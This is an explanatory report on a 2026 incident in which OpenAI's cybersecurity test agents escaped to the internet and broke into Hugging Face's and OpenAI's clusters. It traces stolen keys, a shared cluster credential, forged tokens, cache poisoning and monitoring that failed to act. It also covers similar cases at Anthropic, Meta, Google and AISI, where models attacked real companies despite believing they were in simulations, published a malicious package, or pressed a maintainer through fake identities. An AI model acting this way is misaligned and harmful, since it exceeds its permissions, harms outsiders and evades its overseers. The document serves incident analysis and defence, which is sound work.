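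The companies disagree about how the agents obtained one of these keys, which gave access to other clusters. Hugging Face reports that they read it after gaining root and using the storage driver's tokens. OpenAI says an agent read it with a compromised worker's service account token. If OpenAI is right, the worker's account could read a credential that had nothing to do with previewing datasets, and an intruder may not have needed to take over the node to get it.

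### The VPN key

Another of the 136 keys allowed new machines to join Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects its computers as if they were all on the same local network. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, confirms that the agents used a stolen key.

At 21:23 the agents began adding their own machines to the network. Hugging Face had created the key for the automated system that builds and tests its code, so a machine that used it to join could reach the internal networks where that system ran. The key was reusable, and the agents joined 181 times over the campaign. Most of their machines were short-lived environments at the staging site, and each new one had to join separately, which probably explains the high number.

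Joining the VPN also weakened the protection of Hugging Face systems that relied on network restrictions to block outsiders, including the code repositories. OpenAI reports that the agents used the VPN to get around these restrictions and copy more data.

### One credential for many clusters

Hugging Face ran an internal service that connected staff and programs to its Kubernetes clusters. The service had one credential for all the clusters it managed, and each cluster gave anyone holding that credential full administrator rights. Hugging Face acknowledged that it had set this up wrongly.

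The agents found this credential among the 136 keys and used it at 22:43. A single request to the service returned a list of all its clusters and how to connect to them. OpenAI says the list had about 54 clusters. According to Hugging Face, the agents had administrator rights on two of them within one second.

Delinea points out that sharing a credential also makes an intrusion harder to investigate, because the credential does not show which cluster's copy the intruder used. Speed mattered less than the "one second" suggests because, as trackr.live observes, a person with the same credential could have done the same thing more slowly, though the defenders would have had longer to respond.

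### The signing key

The cluster's secrets included a signing key that Hugging Face used to create identity tokens for its services. A service that receives such a token checks the signature and then accepts the token's information about its holder. The key let the agents make tokens with valid signatures whenever they needed them.

A stolen token normally expires, and the system that issued it has a record of it. An intruder with a stolen signing key can make tokens that the issuing system has no record of, and these work until every service stops accepting the key. A service can still refuse a correctly signed token if, for example, its holder lacks permission for the requested file. Hugging Face could have kept the key in a system that signs tokens on request without revealing the key. But trackr.live notes that an intruder who controls a program allowed to request signatures could request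 them too, so such a system also has to check what it signs.

OpenAI and Hugging Face give different accounts of how the agents used the forged tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face's July timeline reported only that the agents had used them to read their own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that on 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file of CyberGym material from a user's account. Hugging Face's account was probably incomplete, since OpenAI's is more specific and OpenAI had records from the agents themselves.

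### How many nodes and clusters the agents reached

The two companies also describe the extent of the intrusion differently. Hugging Face reports pods on eleven nodes and administrator rights on two clusters at first, and says the agents reached most of the other clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI reports root access on "at least one production node", administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. It also says agents created an ordinary pod in one more connected cluster early on 12 July.

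The figures may be consistent, because OpenAI seems to have reported the minimum it could confirm, while Hugging Face could examine its own clusters as well as the logs from the staging machine. Hugging Face's higher numbers are therefore more likely to reflect the full extent. The agents could have tried to enter any of the roughly 54 listed clusters, but they did not necessarily enter all of them.

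OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator and node-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Other accounts based on Hugging Face's timeline also give about 13 hours, but they may be measuring a different period. Delinea says the worker's service account token was read at 10:10 on 11 July, and the agents became cluster administrators about twelve and a half hours later. OpenAI's first confirmed command did not run until 16:07. From then, the agents took about six and a half hours to become administrators, and the 13 hours would have to include their work in other clusters the next morning.

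The gap may exist because the agents used the HDF5 attack to read the token, which would not have required a command. However, Delinea shows the step as a series of commands, so the companies may disagree about when code first ran.

### About 17,600 actions

The agents did far more than the successful steps suggest. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which it sorted into about 6,280 groups. They span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. noze gives the daily totals:

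| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Taking over the staging machine and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the workers, nodes and first clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

Nearly 5,000 of the agents' 17,600 actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before they had entered any of Hugging Face's servers. Some summaries, including Akamai's, instead place all 17,600 in the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

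ControlPlane classified almost 7,000 of the actions as preparing and moving tools, about 6,200 as reconnaissance, and only 56 as stealing data. Delinea counted 271 actions, or about 1.5 percent of the total, in the phases when the agents moved through the internal systems.

Most of the actions failed or led nowhere, Hugging Face told Fortune (2026). A human intruder usually has to be careful, because failed attempts take time and may attract attention, but the agents could try thousands of approaches, return to old ones and keep whatever worked. Hatagale argues that judging each action separately, as many security tools do, is therefore much less useful, because the few important steps looked much like the thousands around them.

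The total is probably too low. According to Schneier's extract from Hugging Face's summary, the company reconstructed the actions from logs on the staging machine. Agents sometimes worked by other routes. On the evening of 12 July, one of them used OpenAI's Artifactory to download the same 731-megabyte file, and that request probably left nothing in those logs. Hugging Face also wrote about "the agent" throughout, because from its side the work of hundreds of agents looked like one campaign.

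### What the agents could not do

Several of Hugging Face's protections held without anyone having to notice the attack in time. The most important one guarded the main database behind the Hugging Face website, which accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. The agents tried to connect twice, and both attempts timed out. ControlPlane notes that OpenAI had said the agents reached a "production database", but Hugging Face maintains that this was the dataset viewer's internal database and that nobody got into the main one.

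Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations aimed at its credential store and its cluster keys. Amazon's cloud refused every change the agents tried to make with the node's credentials, because Hugging Face had not given the nodes permission to make them. Without these limits, the agents might have gone from controlling pods to altering the cloud account that contained the clusters.

Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face engineers who wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud as a dry run, which checks whether the caller is allowed to do something without doing it. Carreira took this as a sign that the agents weren't trying to break things. That fits the evidence, but the agents never received permission to make destructive changes in the cloud, so the dry runs can't show what they would have done with it. In Kubernetes, where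 they did have permission, they created privileged pods.

The agents came closest to affecting other people's computers through Hugging Face's source code. They had obtained a credential that let them write to a few internal repositories. On 13 July, they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add changes to the main code) and started the automated build. According to OpenAI, this made a build machine run a small program that contacted an outside address.

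The change never became part of a release. Trackr.live reports that Hugging Face's rules on what the build system may run blocked malicious edits to its build scripts, and OpenAI found that the pull request was closed without being merged. The rules were only partly effective, since some of the agents' code apparently ran on a build machine. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised code changes, probably because the temporary branch no longer existed. Hugging Face also found that its published container images and software packages matched their expected fingerprints.

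### What the agents took

Elastic, citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets with solutions to the ExploitGym and CyberGym benchmarks. In one case, an agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. OpenAI also found that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

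The agents copied four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face and read logs of what users had searched for in the dataset viewer. One of the files that HiddenLayer recovered contained 55 configuration objects from a production cluster. Swarm traces found that agents had got into the company's Slack, its internal chat service, and searched it for information about their test.

Some tools in the recovered files had little obvious connection to finding test answers. HiddenLayer describes programs that listed everything in the cloud account, searched backup copies of disks and tried to open another database. It concludes that one could not tell these agents from an intruder with much broader aims from the files alone.

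The agents also exposed stolen material to anyone who found it. One file they left in the public repositories contained a credential for Amazon's cloud that remained valid for at least three hours after the upload. Another contained a database password with no expiry date. Hugging Face had automatically sent the uploaded files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, where paying researchers could still download them weeks later.

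Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces. But the agents had so many valid credentials that the company could not be sure what they had reached, so it replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered.

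## July 2026: the intrusion into OpenAI's own clusters, and how both intrusions were stopped

The agents' last recorded action in the Hugging Face campaign came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access, according to noze. OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done and kept running cybersecurity tests. Agents in those tests had also been attacking OpenAI's own package proxy, Artifactory, and on 19 July they took over one of OpenAI's clusters.

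In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the two intrusions as one. It said the agents moved through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access, and then turned to Hugging Face. In its August technical report, OpenAI instead said that the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, and that the attack on its own clusters played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The dates support the August account, since the takeover at OpenAI came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

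### A trusted image with different contents

The targets in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests ran in containers, and Artifactory kept copies of their container images, as it did of software packages. From 9 July, one agent tried to replace an image that the test system trusted. If the system had then started the agent's target from the replacement, the agent could have run any command on the target and finished its task without exploiting the assigned flaw.

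Related agents published the replacement image in the outside storage account they had entered with a leaked password. The first agent then used a zero-day in how Artifactory stored images from other sites to make it fetch the agents' image and save it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. After this kind of attack, called cache poisoning, anyone who requests the trusted image may receive the attacker's files instead.

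OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked, but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the replacement. Replacing a stored image does not change containers that are already running, so the attack depended on the test system creating or restarting a target afterwards. If that had happened, the agents' code could also have run in unrelated tests. In 2024, Wiz's researchers found a similar danger at Hugging Face, where they could overwrite any image in a store that many customers shared.

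### A signing key left in the cache

On 13 July the agents became administrators of Artifactory for the second time. They put a package of Ruby code in the same storage account and had Artifactory fetch it. Artifactory rebuilt the objects in the package before checking that they were safe, which let the agents run commands on the server. This class of weakness, called unsafe deserialization, also makes pickle files dangerous.

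The agents had the attack ready by 03:06 but waited for a signal from other agents and ran it at 08:46. They took the key Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens and forged an administrator's token. By 09:16 they were using the forged token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

Copies of the key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens remained in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the research network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found them and forged a new administrator's token. Artifactory accepted it, which means nobody had replaced the key in the six days since the theft.

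These agents ran on a different unreleased model from the one behind most of the July attacks. It was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Because the agents could forge a new token at any time, they did not need to hide a program on the server to keep their access.

### From one container to a whole cluster

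Also on 19 July, agents found that the machine running one of Artifactory's containers had a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel. They downloaded a public exploit for the flaw, adapted it and gained root access to the machine.

From there the agents spread by much the same methods that other agents had used at Hugging Face. In its Black Hat talk, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said the agents collected cloud credentials from the metadata service and used Kubernetes service accounts that had more permissions than necessary. They became administrators of a managed cluster, where a cloud provider runs the control programs, and created a privileged pod with a node's disk attached.

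The agents also took tokens for the system that builds and tests OpenAI's sandbox software, and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from an online store for passwords and keys. These secrets included Artifactory's master keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights another group, the credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use these to interfere with the monitoring, but OpenAI describes no attempt to do so.

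The agents used other stolen credentials to set up public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. OpenAI says these may have exposed a small part of its internal sandbox system to the internet. Such exposure could have let outsiders in.

The order of events on 19 July is unclear. In OpenAI's description, the agents gained root access to a node and then moved through the connected systems. In its table of events, however, they read the secrets at 14:43 and first gained root access to the node at 15:59. The table also mentions tokens taken from the disk of a compromised worker, so the agents had probably taken over another machine earlier in the day.

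Meanwhile, some agents took control of the containers that held their own test targets. According to OpenAI, an agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34 by building a working attack on the target program. Responders began stopping the tests three minutes later.

OpenAI says that none of this affected customer data or its products. The public account of this intrusion comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its lawyers hired the security company CrowdStrike, which helped to validate its main findings. The agreed scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded the attack on the clusters.

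### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its own report gives the main signals and what the company did about each:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The runs continue |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool reports a machine scanning the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, which continues |
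| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic, and staff find unauthorised administrators | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reports unusual identity requests linked to Artifactory | Responders stop the ExploitGym runs |

The alert on 27 June correctly reported a port sweep, in which a program tries the network entry points of many machines to see which answer. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had created their first administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before, so a search of the server on 27 June would probably have revealed the accounts.

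The responders' discovery was not widely shared. OpenAI says that when its staff repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or realise the significance of agents communicating. The repair dealt with a faulty server, and the same kind of test started again a day later. Another warning sign came before the restart, when the new server received three requests to fetch outside addresses less than twelve hours after coming online. All three failed.

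OpenAI's report lists no alerts between the tests resuming and 19 July. In that time, agents reached the internet, took over Artifactory again and spent more than two days inside Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. That is fair for mid-July, but in June the monitoring had worked, and people had decided that what it found was not serious enough.

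The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets, gained root access to the node and created their privileged pod. OpenAI explains that the alert concerned unusual requests by Artifactory's cloud identities, and that staff linked those requests to ExploitGym only later. A tool that could halt every test of one kind would have shortened the delay, and OpenAI says it is now building one.

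27 June and 19 July both fell on weekends, as did the outage of 4 and 5 July. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its decisions, but it acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first read a Hugging Face worker's secrets early on Saturday 11 July, and most of the intrusion took place over that weekend. Several of the company's security systems recorded signs of it. Hugging Face used a language model to pick out the important records, and in its first notice the company credited this system with detecting the attack by connecting separate signals.

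However, the system did not call the on-call team. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's timeline, and Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face* both say this was because the system failed to judge how serious the attack was. According to noze, the signals were instead never combined into one picture during the attack. The first explanation is more likely because it agrees with Hugging Face's own notice.

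Hugging Face announced that a high-severity alert would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That would not have helped on 11 July if the system had still given the attack a low rating. ZenML describes a more relevant change, rules that automatically give the highest rating to certain kinds of behaviour. Hugging Face also added tools that flag a token when somebody uses it from an unexpected place.

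The alerts were hard to rate correctly because defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes, as Hugging Face wrote in an extract that skybrian reproduces.

Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, co-wrote a review of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Lee reports that many early probes fell below the level at which Hugging Face's staff would have investigated. The review recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake credential, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder. Agents that test nearly everything they find are likely to try it.

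The responders found that the agents had got in through the software that read dataset settings. They switched it off and cut the agents' access to the internal network.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune on 20 July that the company had probably caught the attack before the people behind it got involved. The next day OpenAI revealed that nobody had been directing it.

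### Two investigations with the same credentials

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, which stored material on Hugging Face, asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company connected the attack with OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating its own clusters. After the alert of 19 July, responders found and copied files that agents had been keeping in the outside storage account. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among these files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

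Two separate intruders could have obtained the same credentials, so OpenAI treated the match only as a sign that the companies might be investigating one incident. Hugging Face then supplied stronger evidence from its records of the attack, which contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

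The companies might have taken much longer to find this out. Hugging Face had records that pointed to OpenAI, but it said in its 16 July notice that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified its agents only because they had left stolen credentials where its staff were looking for something else.

### Shutting down the tests and the models

OpenAI's responders began by stopping the active ExploitGym runs, and by 20 July nobody at the company could start a new one. In the first hours of that day they shut down six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. One administrator account, which an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July, lasted until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after the responders began stopping the runs.

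Deleting accounts would not have been enough, because the agents had a signing key. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the worker nodes it knew the agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, the managed Kubernetes service, a database and the storage systems. It temporarily blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes, and it required each one to run in a micro virtual machine. It first cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the sandbox system entirely.

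OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of unreleased models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted this model. The next day it found another checkpoint (a saved copy from one stage of training) from the same family still in light use, and shut it down.

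That was nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. The late discovery suggests that the company did not have a complete list of where copies of its experimental models were running. Tests of lower-risk cybersecurity skills did not restart automatically either, and OpenAI now approves each workload separately before it can use the affected models again.

### Rebuilding Hugging Face's clusters

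To remove an intruder that had held valid credentials for much of its infrastructure, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset software and arranged with the provider to shut down the staging machine the agents had worked from. It then replaced its credentials and rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch, according to ZenML. It also reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

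Lee says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across the machines, and responders could not tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. To check each piece, responders would have had to reconstruct what an agent had been trying to do, and the records were full of misleading material, including long passages of the agents' written reasoning. Lee argues that rebuilding from a known good copy is safer than relying on such a reconstruction.

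Rebuilding works well for machines that can start from a standard image, like most nodes in a Kubernetes cluster, but it is much harder for systems that hold unique data. According to noze, the agents read the dataset viewer's internal database but never wrote to it, so Hugging Face had less reason to distrust its contents.

### Attack records that commercial models would not read

Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 actions from the agents' logs, far too many to study by hand. Its staff wanted language models to work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from distractions. They first tried commercial models that leading AI companies offer over the internet. The requests had to include large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them.

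Hugging Face's first notice did not name the models. Its later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze and ZenML. In Hugging Face's view, the filters could not tell someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. Their requests can be almost identical. Both may ask a model to explain a piece of exploit code, the attacker to improve it and the responder to find out what it did.

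Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, which also kept the attack records inside the company. Those records contained credentials, some of which might still have worked.

GLM-5.2 helped the staff decode material that the agents had disguised, using a key the agents had left in the logs. This uncovered stolen secrets that the company's first scan had missed. It may have been the most valuable result for the response, since a company may not replace a credential it doesn't know was stolen. The model also helped build tools for browsing the agents' actions.

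Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. That probably describes the first pass through the log, because on 16 July the company was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it published its detailed timeline eleven days later.

Language models also make mistakes in this kind of work, as Wijk and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face did not say in its notice how often GLM-5.2 was wrong, but the company could compare the agents' logs with its own records of what happened on its servers, which is a better check than asking the model again.

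Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That may be expensive. Under the notice, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without powerful servers, and another replied that a few small machines could run GLM-5.2 at moderate cost.

### The dispute over the refusals

The incident soon became part of a debate about American AI policy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said the filters hurt defenders. He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. Delangue argued that defenders cannot depend on tools that may suspend their account or refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

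Delangue has a stake in the question, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and he has opposed restrictions on them. The company was more cautious in its notice. It said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and that it was sharing its findings with the providers.

Forlini's article describes the pressure on providers but quotes none of them. In June the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's limits on cybersecurity tasks. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its limits were reliable. If a provider had loosened its filters for anyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, attackers could have made the same claim. The group that used Claude Code for break-ins in 2025 had made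 a similar one, pretending to carry out defensive tests.

The filters also do much of what they are meant to do, as the ExploitGym study found with GPT-5.5. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without them.

OpenAI responded publicly by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, offering to help Hugging Face's staff use its models for defence, and encouraging other defenders to apply. The programme decides in advance whom to trust, so a filter does not have to infer a user's intentions from the text. But Hugging Face joined only after the intrusion, and any organisation that has not applied before an attack begins will also lack this access when it needs it.

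Approved access does not keep the records confidential either. They contained live credentials and details of Hugging Face's internal systems, and a commercial service would have received all of it. If Hugging Face had sent the records to OpenAI's models that week, it would have given the evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack, at a time when neither company knew those agents were responsible.

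The refusals made the investigation harder, but there is little evidence that they prolonged the intrusion. The agents lost their access on 13 July, and Hugging Face has said the blocked requests were part of its analysis of the logs, some of which it recovered only while shutting the agents out. It did not say in its notice how much time it lost before it changed models.

### OpenAI's estimate of an earlier alarm

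After the incident, OpenAI extended its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. The company already monitored agents that wrote code for its staff this way, but had paid less attention to research tests. OpenAI says that if its present system had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

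The claim is plausible because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, including when they tried to mislead automated graders. They had also been on the internet for three days before they read the first Hugging Face secret, so there was plenty of activity to detect.

But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight about its own product. It improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents had done, so the adjusted monitor should recognise the same events. A fairer test would use a new kind of misbehaviour, or count how many harmless runs the monitor flags each day, because staff who receive too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

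On 27 June responders had an alert, had traced it to the right test and knew about the message board, but the test continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds, and is settling who has the authority to halt one. Under the new rules, the agents would probably have lost their test environment two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, even without the new monitoring.

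## July to December 2026: similar incidents elsewhere, and the dispute over the cause

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that a model had broken into real companies' systems during a security test, and OpenAI had reported a second, smaller case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had attacked outsiders too. Only the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests are known to have broken through a network boundary to reach the internet. In the companies' other cases somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened it on purpose in its test.

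### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

Anthropic started its check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into an outside organisation.

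All six took place in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that measures AI models' hacking ability for their developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

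In one exercise, the made-up company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, so in four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and it continued the attack.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's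 systems. The scanner had much the same weakness as Hugging Face's dataset workers: it opened strangers' uploads while holding credentials that worked elsewhere.

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model. When it couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise.

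Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

### A fourth case and a harsher judgement

In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

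In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend). Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after a series of experiments.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the PyPI attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown single results from the incident, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue and had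 been reckless about the harm it might cause.

The other models behaved differently in the same kind of experiment. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic also tested chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI extended after July, on Anthropic's own incidents. The monitor missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested.

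In a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

### One supplier behind four developers' incidents

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests. A fictional target again had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site through a basic flaw (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

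Meta disclosed its incident the next day. According to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it could go online because of a mistake by Irregular. Meta said only that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The Business Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds a report that the model altered the hacked company's internal systems.

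Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the model guessed a password in one case and used credentials found in public repositories in the others. Google emphasised that Gemini stopped each time. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked. However, Gemini had already used other people's credentials by the time it stopped, so the checks had worked only in part.

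Irregular said that all these breaches came from one issue, which it reported to the developers in late July and has since fixed. It also insisted that no model had escaped a sandbox. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, while one badly configured test points to poor management of a supplier.

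That is a good explanation of how the models got online, but not of why one model stopped when it recognised a real company and another continued. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's began in January, so the shared mistake, an open connection, may have gone unnoticed for about six months.

### The UK study

AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

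Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the 43 runs that used it, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so that rate is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the accounts and files it had left there and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had used notes on the package proxy.

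On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox and no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only an attentive person prevented harm.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the exercise was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. This weakens the idea that impossible tasks alone explain what happened at OpenAI.

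*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

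None of the incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google or AISI is known to have begun with a malicious dataset, although Meta has said little about how its model got in.

### Malicious models since July

Attackers kept uploading malicious files to Hugging Face after the July intrusion, but the campaigns researchers reported in November targeted the site's users. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes one that JFrog discovered on 24 November. A new account published what looked like a small language model but was a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the computer that had uploaded it and sent that computer's secrets to Hugging Face, where the attackers were collecting stolen data. The secrets showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built the model. Hugging Face disabled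 the campaign's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Three days later malspark, which had scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, reported five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of them contained a hidden program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. malspark's headline counts every download as a victim, which is probably too high, because the attackers added the instruction that starts the Windows program only on 26 November, a day before the report.

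Both campaigns could do harm only if somebody loaded a model on their own computer. Neither used a dataset or rented sandboxes to get into Hugging Face's servers. The July intrusion is still the clearest public example of a dataset being used to reach a platform's clusters.

### Ordinary weaknesses and a great many attempts

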